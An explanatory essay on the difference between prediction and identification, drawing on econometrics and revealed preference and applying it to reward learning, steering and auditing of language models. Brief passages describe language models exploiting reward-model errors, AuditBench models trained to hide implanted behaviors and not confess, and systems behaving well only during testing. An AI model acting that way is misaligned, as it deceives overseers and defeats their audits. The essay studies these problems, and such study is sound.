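# Prediction and Identification in AI Alignment

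## Fitting behavior and recovering what produces it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Many of its methods have two steps. A researcher fits a model to a person's choices, an AI system's answers or other behavior, and then treats some part of the fitted model as what actually produced that behavior, such as the person's values or the system's beliefs, abilities or goals. The second step can fail even when the model fits the behavior perfectly, because quite different values or goals can lead to exactly the same behavior.

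Here, prediction means reproducing or forecasting observations that come from the same conditions as the data. Identification means that unlimited data of that kind, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for the underlying quantity the researcher wants to recover. Economists encountered the difference about a century ago, when they tried to estimate demand curves from market records.

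### A market with two unknown curves

Take a market for one good, with a price $p$ and a quantity sold $q$ each day:

$$\text{demand: } q = 10 - p + u \qquad\qquad \text{supply: } q = p + v$$

When the price rises by one, buyers want one unit less and sellers offer one unit more. The terms $u$ and $v$ are shocks, or daily shifts, in what buyers want and in what sellers can offer. They are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions around zero with the same variance. An analyst sees only the price and the quantity, not the shocks.

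Each day the price settles where the two amounts match. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving gives

$$p = 5 + \frac{u - v}{2}, \qquad q = 5 + \frac{u + v}{2}.$$

A day of eager buyers raises both price and quantity. A day of plentiful supply raises quantity and lowers price. Now let the analyst regress quantity on price, which means drawing the straight line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of price and quantity divided by the variance of price:

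$$\text{slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u) - \operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(u) + \operatorname{Var}(v)} = 0.$$

The line is flat at $q = 5$, though the true slopes are $-1$ and $+1$. No other straight line predicts sales from price better in this market, and because the shocks are normal, no curve does either. A trader who learns tomorrow's price should guess that sales will be five. But someone who mistakes the flat line for the demand curve will wrongly conclude that buyers do not care about price.

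Suppose next that demand does not shift, so that $u = 0$ every day. Then $p = 5 - v/2$ and $q = 5 + v/2$, so every observation lies on the line $q = 10 - p$, and the regression recovers the demand curve, with slope $-1$. If supply does not shift instead, the regression recovers the supply curve, with slope $+1$. Buyers respond to price in the same way in all of these cases, and only the source of the variation differs.

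*What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) explains that a fitted curve comes out closer to the demand curve when supply varies more, and closer to the supply curve when demand varies more. The cases in between are probably the misleading ones. If the supply shocks have four times the variance of the demand shocks, the fitted slope is $-0.6$, which looks like a plausible demand curve but understates the buyers' response by two fifths.

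Mistakes of this kind have a long history. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits the economist Philip Wright with spotting one in 1915, when what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was in fact a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. A more famous case is the "Giffen good", a product that people buy more of when its price rises. The first recorded example was English wheat in the late nineteenth century. Brunt, in *Giffen's Good*, went back to Giffen's data and found that demand for wheat fell as its price rose, and that it appears to rise only when the analyst misidentifies the demand curve.

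### When several answers fit

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the problem its standard form. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, mixes them together and passes off the mixtures as the originals. In the market above, the prankster might add two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and call the result demand, then add two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply and call that supply:

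$$q = \tfrac{20}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}p + u', \qquad q = 4 + \tfrac{1}{5}p + v',$$

where $u' = (2u+v)/3$ and $v' = (2u+3v)/5$. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as they should. Every pair of price and quantity that satisfies the true equations satisfies these too. An analyst who knows only the signs of the slopes could collect prices forever without catching the fraud.

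Some notation makes this exact. Let $\theta$ stand for one complete candidate account of what produces the data (here the slopes, the levels of the curves and the behavior of the shocks), let $\Theta$ be the collection of all accounts that the assumptions allow, and let $P_\theta$ be the probability distribution of observations that $\theta$ would generate. Two accounts are observationally equivalent when they generate the same distribution:

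$$P_{\theta} = P_{\theta'}.$$

Identification holds when this never happens to two different accounts:

$$P_{\theta} = P_{\theta'} \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta = \theta' \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \in \Theta.$$

If $P_0$ is the distribution that the observations actually follow, the identified set contains every account that matches it:

$$\Theta_I = \{\theta \in \Theta : P_\theta = P_0\}.$$

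With more than one member in that set, the quantity is partially identified:

$$|\Theta_I| > 1.$$

A researcher often wants only one feature of $\theta$, such as the demand slope. That feature is identified if it has the same value for every member of the set, even if the members differ in every other way.

Partial identification can still be informative. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, works through the case of missing answers. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question and 60 percent of those say yes. Then 48 percent of the whole group said yes. The 20 percent who did not answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share is between 48 and 68 percent. To get a single number, the pollster has to assume something more, for instance that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, which gives 60 percent.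 This is an identifying assumption, a restriction that shrinks the identified set and cannot be checked with the same data.

Identifying assumptions work the same way in the market. If the analyst knows only that demand slopes down and supply slopes up, any such pair of slopes fits the data. Suppose the analyst also knows that the two shocks are independent. The prankster's version now fails, because $u'$ and $v'$ both contain $u$ and $v$ and therefore move together. Other versions survive, however. For candidate slopes $d$ and $s$, the implied shocks are $q - dp$ and $q - sp$ (apart from constants), and their covariance is

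$$\operatorname{Var}(q) - (d+s)\operatorname{Cov}(p,q) + ds\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

Price and quantity have equal variance and zero covariance here, so the expression is zero exactly when $ds = -1$. The true pair $(-1, 1)$ satisfies this condition, as do $(-2, \tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, 2)$. The possible slopes form a hyperbola. Tamer traces this general result for markets with uncorrelated shocks to Leamer's *Is it a Demand Curve, or is it a Supply Curve?* (1981). A single pair, $(-1, 1)$, remains only if the analyst also knows that the two shocks have equal variance.

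How much an assumption narrows the possible answers depends on the data. In the market where supply shocks have four times the variance, assuming independence limits the demand slope to between $-5/3$ and $-3/5$, while the supply slope could still be any positive number. Limits on the size of the shocks can also help. Petterson, Seim and Shapiro (2022), in *Bounds on a Slope from Size Restrictions on Economic Shocks*, used judgments about how large shocks could plausibly be to learn about price responses in the grain market.

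Observing something that shifts supply but not demand can identify the demand curve. Koopmans added rainfall, which affects the harvest but, by assumption, not the demand for it. Suppose each extra unit of rain adds one unit to supply, so that $q = p + r + v$. An extra unit of rain then lowers the price by a half and raises the quantity by a half, and the ratio of the two changes is $-1$, the demand slope. This has the same effect as holding demand fixed did earlier. The method works only if rain affects the harvest, and it identifies only the demand curve. Recovering the supply curve would require a further assumption or a variable that shifts demand but not supply.

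### Too little data, too many answers, a false model

An analyst can get the demand slope wrong for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

A shortage of data is a problem of estimation. With 100 days of records from the original market, the fitted slope will typically miss its long-run value by about 0.1, and with 10,000 days by about 0.01. Koopmans set this problem aside by supposing that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which real samples only approach. The identification problem remains even then. In the market with equal variances, 10,000 days of prices bring the fitted slope very close to zero, but the demand slope is not zero. To find it, the analyst needs a new kind of observation, such as rainfall, or an assumption from outside the data.

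The model itself may also be false, which is called misspecification. Suppose rain also keeps some buyers at home, so that each unit of rain cuts demand by half a unit, but the analyst does not know this. An extra unit of rain now lowers the price by 0.75 and raises the quantity by 0.25. The analyst divides the change in quantity by the change in price, as before, and reports a demand slope of $-1/3$. This estimate is wrong because the model omits rain's effect on demand. The slope is still identified under the assumed model, so more data makes the estimate more precise and the analyst more confident in it without correcting the error.

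So more data of the same kind solves only the first problem, though it can sometimes expose a false model. If an analyst assumes that demand never shifts, every observation must lie on one downward-sloping line, so a cloud of points refutes the assumption and leaves the identified set empty. The mistake about rain is harder to find because nothing in the records of price, quantity and rainfall contradicts it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates refutable from non-refutable assumptions by whether data can contradict them, and quotes a 1950 warning from Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model because it makes the interesting quantity identifiable. Such a model is tempting because a single number is more useful than a range, and the assumption that produces the number may be untestable.

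### Policies, rewards and language models

In alignment, the observations are usually actions rather than prices. The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe its parts compactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A warehouse robot can serve as an example.

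The state $s$ is the robot's situation at one moment, say its position and battery charge. The action $a$ is what it does next, such as moving forward or recharging. The transition law gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state and action; a move might succeed nine times in ten. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step, perhaps 10 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the total over time is

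$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery worth 10 that comes three steps later counts for $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total.

An observer who watches the robot long enough can learn its policy, at least in the states it visits. The observer can't see the reward function, and as Skalse and colleagues show, several reward functions can fit the same behavior even with unlimited data. Recovering the reward function from the policy is therefore roughly like recovering the demand curve from the market records.

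A language model is also a policy in this sense. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. Unlike a market or a person, a language model is open to inspection. Researchers can record and alter its activations, which are the numbers its network computes, layer by layer, between the prompt and the response. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples or with a reward, to change how it responds.

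How much a wrong answer about a reward, belief or goal matters depends on how people use the fitted model. They may optimize against it. For example, developers often fit a reward model, which scores responses, to human comparisons between outputs, and then train a language model to earn high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a language model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

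People may also use the fitted model to intervene. In activation steering, a researcher finds a direction in the activations that correlates with some behavior and adds it while the language model runs. This often changes the response as intended, but *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that the edit may have given the language model a new internal state to compute from, or only pushed it toward the same output by another route.

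They may also use it for auditing, to judge whether a system has a tendency that its ordinary answers do not reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors, trained them not to confess, and had an automated investigator examine them with various tools. Because the researchers had implanted the behaviors, they could check whether the investigator's conclusions were correct.

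## When a good prediction supports a further use

Anyone who optimizes against a fitted model, intervenes through it or audits with it needs the right answer to a specific question. That answer can be identified even when the rest of the true account is not, as with the demand slope.

This gives a test for any downstream use. Let $g(\theta)$ be the answer that the use requires if $\theta$ is the true account. The use is safe if

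$$g(\theta) = g(\theta') \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \in \Theta_I.$$

Near agreement is often enough. Someone who can live with an error of $\varepsilon$ needs only that no two members differ by more than that:

$$\sup_{\theta,\theta' \in \Theta_I} |g(\theta) - g(\theta')| \le \varepsilon.$$

The function $g$ must describe the conditions of the use, which may be very different from those that produced the data. The test also requires the true account to be in the set. If a false assumption has excluded it, the remaining accounts can all give the same wrong answer.

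### A monopolist and a tax

The economist Jacob Marschak made the case for recovering only what a decision needs in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), with the example of a monopolist who pays a tax. Suppose the firm faces the demand curve $p = 100 - q$, has no costs and pays a tax of $t$ on each unit. Its profit is $(100 - q - t)q$, which is largest at

$$q = \frac{100 - t}{2}.$$

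With a tax of 20, the firm sells 40 units at a price of 60. A government analyst sees the tax, the price and the sales, and knows that costs are zero, but does not know the demand curve.

If the tax will stay at 20, the analyst can forecast sales of 40 without any theory. If the tax has ranged from 10 to 30, for reasons unrelated to demand, a regression of sales on the tax gives $q = 50 - t/2$. The analyst can then predict sales at a tax of 25 without knowing why the firm behaves as it does.

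Now suppose the tax has always been 20 and the government is considering 40. Every past record shows sales of 40 units, so extrapolation gives 40 again. To do better, the analyst has to make assumptions about buyers and the firm. Suppose demand is a straight line, $p = a - bq$, and the firm maximizes profit. It then charges $(a+t)/2$ and sells $(a-t)/(2b)$. The observed price of 60 gives $a = 100$, and the observed sales of 40 then give $b = 1$. At a tax of 40, the firm will therefore sell 30 units at a price of 70. Tax revenue will rise from 800 to 1,200, rather than to the 1,600 given by extrapolation.

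This answer depends heavily on the demand curve being a straight line. Suppose instead that demand has a constant elasticity $e$, meaning that a one percent rise in price always cuts sales by about $e$ percent. The firm then charges $te/(e-1)$, and the observed price implies that $e = 1.5$. At a tax of 40, the price doubles to 120, sales fall to about 14 and tax revenue falls to about 566. Both demand curves fit the records perfectly, but they give opposite answers about whether a higher tax would bring in more money.

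Sales will fall under all of these demand curves. Whatever the demand curve, a higher tax per unit would not lead a profit-maximizing firm to sell more. If an extra five units weren't worth selling at a tax of 20, they are worth even less at 40. The records are therefore enough to rule out an increase in sales, but not to determine the tax's effect on revenue. Economists now call the advice to look only for what a decision requires "Marschak's maxim".

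### Borrowing variation from somewhere else

An analyst can sometimes predict the effect of a new tax without choosing a demand curve. Suppose the monopolist has a cost of $c$ per unit, so that its profit is $(100 - q - c - t)q$. The quantity it chooses then depends only on the sum $c + t$. If the tax has always been 20 but the cost has varied, the analyst can predict sales at a tax of 40 and a cost of zero by looking up what the firm sold when the cost was 20. It sold 30 units, and it will sell the same number under the new tax because the sum is still 40.

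Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, use this reasoning to predict what government programs will do before anyone introduces them. One of their cases is PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid parents whose children attended school. School was already free, so the data contained no variation in its price. But a child who went to school gave up a wage. Let a household have other income $y$, let the child's wage be $w$ and the subsidy $\tau$, and let $s$ equal 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The household can spend

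$$y + w(1-s) + \tau s = (y + \tau) + (w - \tau)(1 - s).$$

A household with an income of 100, a child's wage of 30 and a subsidy of 10 therefore has the same options as an unsubsidized household with an income of 110 and a wage of 20. The analyst finds unsubsidized households with that income and wage and checks how many send their children to school.

The data must contain such households. Families with different wages and incomes must also not differ systematically in how much they value schooling, and the subsidy must affect families only through their budgets. These identifying assumptions are much weaker than a complete model of the family. PROGRESA began as a randomized experiment, so predictions could also be checked against its measured effects. In earlier work with a fuller model, Todd and Wolpin forecast those effects well using only data on families who did not receive the payments.

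### The Lucas critique

The monopolist's customers keep the same demand curve whatever the tax. Many relationships are less stable, because people act on what they expect and a new policy changes their expectations. The economist Robert Lucas used this point against the large economic models of the day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that the features that made them forecast well were unrelated to evaluating policies.

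One of his targets was the supposed trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of a good rise can't tell whether demand for that good has strengthened or all prices are rising. Sellers therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. In simplified form,

$$y = y^* + b(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $y$ is output, $y^*$ its trend, $\pi$ inflation and $\pi^e$ expected inflation. Say that $b$ is 0.5 and that sellers have long expected inflation of 2 percent. The records then follow the line $y = y^* - 1 + 0.5\pi$, and a year of 4 percent inflation brings output one percent above trend.

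A government might conclude that permanent inflation of 4 percent would keep output one percent above trend forever. But once sellers expect 4 percent, the constant in the equation drops from $-1$ to $-2$ and average output returns to trend. The slope can change too. If inflation becomes more erratic, sellers attribute more of each price rise to general inflation and change their output less in response. No one could tell from the old records whether the trade-off was fixed or depended on expectations, because expectations never changed during that period.

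Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that invest in new equipment. The standard method treated any such credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with an average of five years between credits, would have about 4.5 times the effect on investment that the standard method implied.

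Lucas thought economists could assess policy rules that are stable and well understood, because they can work out what people will expect under them. Those who take his critique to rule out any prediction about a new policy therefore go further than he did. The critique also has little force where a policy leaves expectations unchanged, and it does not show that a shift will always be large enough to matter.

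The usual remedy is to estimate things that a policy should not change, such as preferences and production technology. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high and stable that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. This result depends on the estimated preferences holding at tax rates that nobody has observed. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the record of this approach "at best, mixed" and noted that economic data had yielded few of the stable parameters it needs.

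### Counterfactuals that survive an unknown reward

A prediction about a new policy can be reliable even when the preferences behind the predicted choices remain unknown. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, worked out which predictions are reliable in this way when people or firms make a series of choices over time. One of their examples is a firm that decides each year whether to operate.

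The table gives two accounts of such a firm's payoffs, with invented numbers. In the first, the firm can sell its equipment if it closes. In the second, the equipment is worthless, but opening costs less and the yearly profit is lower. The discount factor is 0.9, and the firm receives its first year's profit a year after opening.

| | Equipment can be sold | Equipment is worthless |
|---|---|---|
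| Cost of opening | 20 | 11 |
| Profit per year | 3 | 2 |
| Payment on closing | 10 | 0 |
| Value of opening and staying open | 7 | 7 |
| The same, with a grant of 5 for opening | 12 | 12 |
| The same, if the state refunds half the cost of opening | 17 | 12.5 |
| The same, with a 5 percent yearly risk of destruction | −2.3 | 0.8 |

Opening and closing a year later is worth $-11$ in both accounts, and the two also agree on the value of any other plan for a firm that starts out closed. For a firm that is already open, the values differ by 10 whatever it does next, so its best choice is the same in both accounts. No amount of data on the firm's choices can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

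An analyst can use either account to predict the effect of the grant, but not of the refund, because the refund is half of an unknown cost. If a flood could destroy the firm in any year, opening becomes a bad idea in one account but remains a good one in the other. More generally, analysts can usually predict the effect of adding known sums to payoffs, but usually not the effect of scaling unknown payoffs or changing what follows from an action. Rawat and Rust show that rewards fitting the same behavior can imply different behavior once the transition law changes.

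Economists often set the value of the equipment to zero just to get a single answer. An identifying assumption that fixes a value in advance like this is called an anchor. This one doesn't make a forecast about grants less accurate, but it may make a forecast about floods badly wrong.

If the transition law stays the same, a good prediction of an agent's actions can be enough to compare policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes that the agent picks better actions more often, according to a standard formula, and that the analyst knows the discount factor. The difference in value between any two policies is then identified, although the reward is not. The analyst can use the logarithm of each action's observed probability as a substitute reward. An action that the agent takes 90 percent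 of the time gets $-0.11$, and one it takes 10 percent of the time gets $-2.30$. These numbers may be far from the true rewards, but the errors add up to an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, so they cancel when the analyst compares policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring the same idea to reward learning under the name of ambiguity tolerance. Let $f(R)$ be the behavior that a reward function $R$ produces, and let $g(R)$ be whatever an application would compute from $R$. The application tolerates the ambiguity in the behavior if

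$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

This is the test for safe use, with behavior as the data. Suppose an engineer infers a reward from the behavior of a warehouse robot that follows the formula above. Using that reward to train another robot in the same warehouse passes the test, but using it to train one for a warehouse with slippery floors, where moves fail more often, generally does not. Skalse and Abate add that whether the inferred preferences are the real ones matters for understanding an agent's motives, but not for merely imitating it.

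### When a forecast is all a decision needs

Some decisions require no knowledge of causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with one deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella's owner needs only a forecast. The other person needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If $x$ is the action, $y$ the outcome and $u$ the benefit, the full effect of acting is

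$$\frac{du}{dx} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dx}.$$

An umbrella does not affect the rain, so $dy/dx$ is zero and the last term vanishes. The rest depends on whether it will rain, which a forecast can predict. Any theory of weather that fits the records equally well leads to the same decision about taking an umbrella.

Kleinberg and colleagues' example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans insured by Medicare. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year has gone through a painful, expensive operation for little benefit. About 1.4 percent of patients died in the first month and 4.2 percent in the next eleven. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused, and used earlier insurance claims to predict the later ones. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted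 risk, about 24 percent died in those eleven months. They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients of median risk instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect about $158 million.

This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how the operation affects a patient's survival. It does assume that the forecast carries over to eligible patients who had no operation, and that the operation has little effect on deaths after the first month. I think the case for prediction is strong here because a doctor can defend both assumptions on medical grounds, whereas a good fit alone could not justify them.

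### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. Predictions about people often do affect the outcome, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies this effect. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

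Suppose that 5 percent of borrowers would default if the bank charged nothing extra for risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual rate. A forecast of $f$ percent then produces a default rate of

$$5 + 0.5f.$$

The bank starts from records with no risk charge and predicts a 5 percent default rate. It sets its interest rates based on that forecast, and 7.5 percent default. It retrains on the new records and predicts 7.5 percent, and 8.75 percent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10 percent, where prediction and outcome match. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the data it helps to produce. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the forecast affects the data weakly enough. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default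 rate instead of 0.5, the forecasts would go from 5 to 11 to 18.2 percent and keep rising.

At the stable point, the bank's average forecast is exactly right, although its own interest rates cause half of the defaults. Records from that point alone are equally consistent with borrowers defaulting 10 percent of the time whatever interest rate they are charged. The bank can keep forecasting defaults under its present rates, but it cannot tell from those records how lower rates would affect defaults. To find out, it would have to vary the rates or use records from before it charged for risk.

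### What optimization, intervention and auditing require

For optimization, the members of the identified set can disagree about how good each option is, as long as the option that the optimizer picks is close to the best under all of them. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under account $\theta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ should satisfy

$$\max_\pi V_\theta(\pi) - V_\theta(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta_I.$$

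The maximum is taken over every policy the optimizer could reach, including ones that produce outputs unlike any in the data. A reward model can therefore be safe for choosing between two ordinary responses but unsafe as a target for long training.

Accounts that predict equally well can guide an intervention only if they agree about its effect. For example, two accounts of a language model's activations may both predict its ordinary responses but disagree about what happens when a researcher alters one of those activations. The researcher then has to make the change and measure the result, which rules out some of the accounts.

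An auditor can rule out a hidden tendency in a system only if no member of the identified set has it, and can confirm the tendency only if every member has it. A system without the tendency and one that behaves well only during testing can give identical answers throughout a test of any length, in which case both stay in the set.

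## Utility inferred from choices

Economists inferred what people want from what they buy long before anyone tried it with machines. They describe a person's wants with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the person picks the affordable option with the highest number. Nobody can observe utility. In 1938, Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern economics showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

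Samuelson proposed to start from purchases. A buyer who takes one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and a consistent buyer should not later reveal the opposite. In 1948 he showed how enough choices between two goods could trace out the buyer's indifference curves, which join equally good bundles. By then he was trying to recover utility more than to eliminate it. The economist Alan Isaac notes that Samuelson treated the choice-based and utility-based approaches as complementary by 1947. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, puts the change earlier, around mid-1938, and rejects the common picture of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviorist.

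### Afriat's test

Suppose a shop records the prices $p^t$ and the bundle $x^t$ that a buyer takes on each visit $t$. Write $x^t \, R \, y$ if the bundle $y$ cost no more than $x^t$ on that visit, and $x^t \, P \, y$ if it cost strictly less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any cycle of the form

$$x^{t_1} \, R \, x^{t_2} \, R \cdots R \, x^{t_K} \quad\text{and}\quad x^{t_K} \, P \, x^{t_1}.$$

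Anyone who maximizes a utility that rises with quantity must satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem that a finite purchase record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. A function fits the record if it rates each purchase at least as high as everything else the buyer could have afforded.

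Two purchases are enough to see the test at work.

| | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Bundle (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the buyer chooses the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). On the first visit the buyer spends 5, while the other bundle costs only 4, so the buyer could have had that bundle plus a little more of both goods. The bundle (1, 2) must therefore have the higher utility. The second visit implies the reverse, so no increasing utility function fits both choices.

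If the bundles are swapped, the buyer spends 4 on (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and cannot afford the other bundle, which costs 5. The bundle not chosen on the second visit is also unaffordable, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one bundle over the other, and the record passes the test.

A record of choices can fail the test only because of the assumption that more is better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would fit every record, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

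Afriat's theorem also gives a way to build utilities that fit. The analyst looks for numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ that satisfy

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s, t,$$

and then sets

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right].$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of purchase $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that visit. In the swapped record, let (2, 1) be purchase 1 and (1, 2) purchase 2. On each visit, the bundle the buyer didn't take cost one unit more than the budget, so with both $\lambda$s equal to 1 the inequalities become $u^2 \le u^1 + 1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 + 1$. If $u^1$ is 0, then $u^2$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1. A value of ½ describes a buyer who prefers (1, 2), and −½ describes one who prefers (2, 1). The textbook utility $x_1 x_2$ also fits, and it ranks the two bundles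 equally.

The record therefore doesn't show which of the two purchases the buyer likes better, but it still lets us predict a later choice. Suppose the prices change to (1, 1) and the buyer has 3 to spend. Either old bundle is now affordable. If the buyer took more than two units of the first good, the new bundle would have cost less than the 4 the buyer spent on (2, 1) at prices (1, 2), and choosing it now would complete a forbidden cycle. The same argument applies to the second good, so the buyer will take between one and two units of each.

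### What purchases leave open

Purchases at many more prices would narrow down the ranking of bundles, but not the utility numbers assigned to them. The utility functions below all rank bundles in the same order, so they predict the same purchases.

| Bundle | $x_1 x_2$ | $\sqrt{x_1 x_2}$ | $\ln(x_1 x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 2.20 |

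In one column, the gain from the second bundle to the third is larger than the gain from the first to the second. In the next column the two gains are equal, and in the last the gain from the second to the third is smaller. An analyst can't determine from purchases which column is right. Purchases leave open both the curvature of utility, meaning whether each further improvement matters less than the one before, and its intensity, meaning how much any improvement matters.

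Utility inferred from choices also cannot be compared between people. Multiplying one buyer's utility by a thousand changes none of that buyer's purchases, so a government that wants to give a scarce good to whoever would gain most from it cannot identify that person from sales records.

Choices between gambles can reveal the curvature of a person's utility function if we assume that the person maximizes expected utility. If such a person is indifferent between (2, 2) for certain and an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3), then the two gains in the table are equal for that person. These choices still don't show how one person's gains compare with another's.

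### Reading strength from inconsistency

Real people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, and one such reversal can be enough to fail GARP. Random-utility models allow for this by supposing that the utility of an option varies from one occasion to the next. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of option $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, independently of the other options. The difference between the utilities of $x$ and $y$ then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s$, with

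$$d = \mu(x) - \mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y),$$

and the person picks $x$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

This turns choice frequencies into utility gaps. If $s$ is 1, a person who picks $x$ over $y$ 84 percent of the time has a utility gap of 1 between them, and one who does so 97.7 percent of the time has a gap of 2. The relative sizes of these gaps come from the assumed shape of the noise. With logistic noise, another common assumption, the second gap would be about 2.25 times the first instead of twice.

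The assumption can also be badly wrong. Almost anyone offered 10 or 11 dollars takes the 11 every time, so the inferred utility gap is enormous. But the extra dollar matters very little, and people choose it consistently only because the comparison is easy. Choice frequencies measure how much people care only if all the comparisons are about equally hard. Even then, adding a constant to every $\mu$ or multiplying every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst still has to choose a zero and a unit.

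### Whether anything lies behind the choices

On one view, none of this is a loss, because utility is only a way of writing down a pattern of choice. The function $x_1 x_2$ and its square root represent the same pattern, so asking which is the buyer's real utility would be like asking whether a room's real temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a broader version that covers goals and beliefs together. They ask when an observer can treat a system as if it were pursuing a goal, leaving aside whether it "truly" is. They prove that every system has some such description, possibly a trivial one, and note that it rarely has only one. So an observer learns very little about a system from the mere fact that an as-if description fits it.

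The economist Amartya Sen thought that people's choices could fail entirely to reflect their preferences. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. If they stay silent out of a sense of duty, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prisoner cares a great deal about the other's sentence, which may be true of neither.

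Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought they were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they had to avoid unobservable states of mind. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example from the philosophers Dietrich and List, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the office has none. Someone who doesn't know what he believes can infer little about his tastes from his walk.

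Games make the problem worse. A firm may stay out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a price war. The incumbent then never has to choose between a price war and peaceful competition, so no choice reveals which it prefers, even though that preference helps explain why the firm stayed out.

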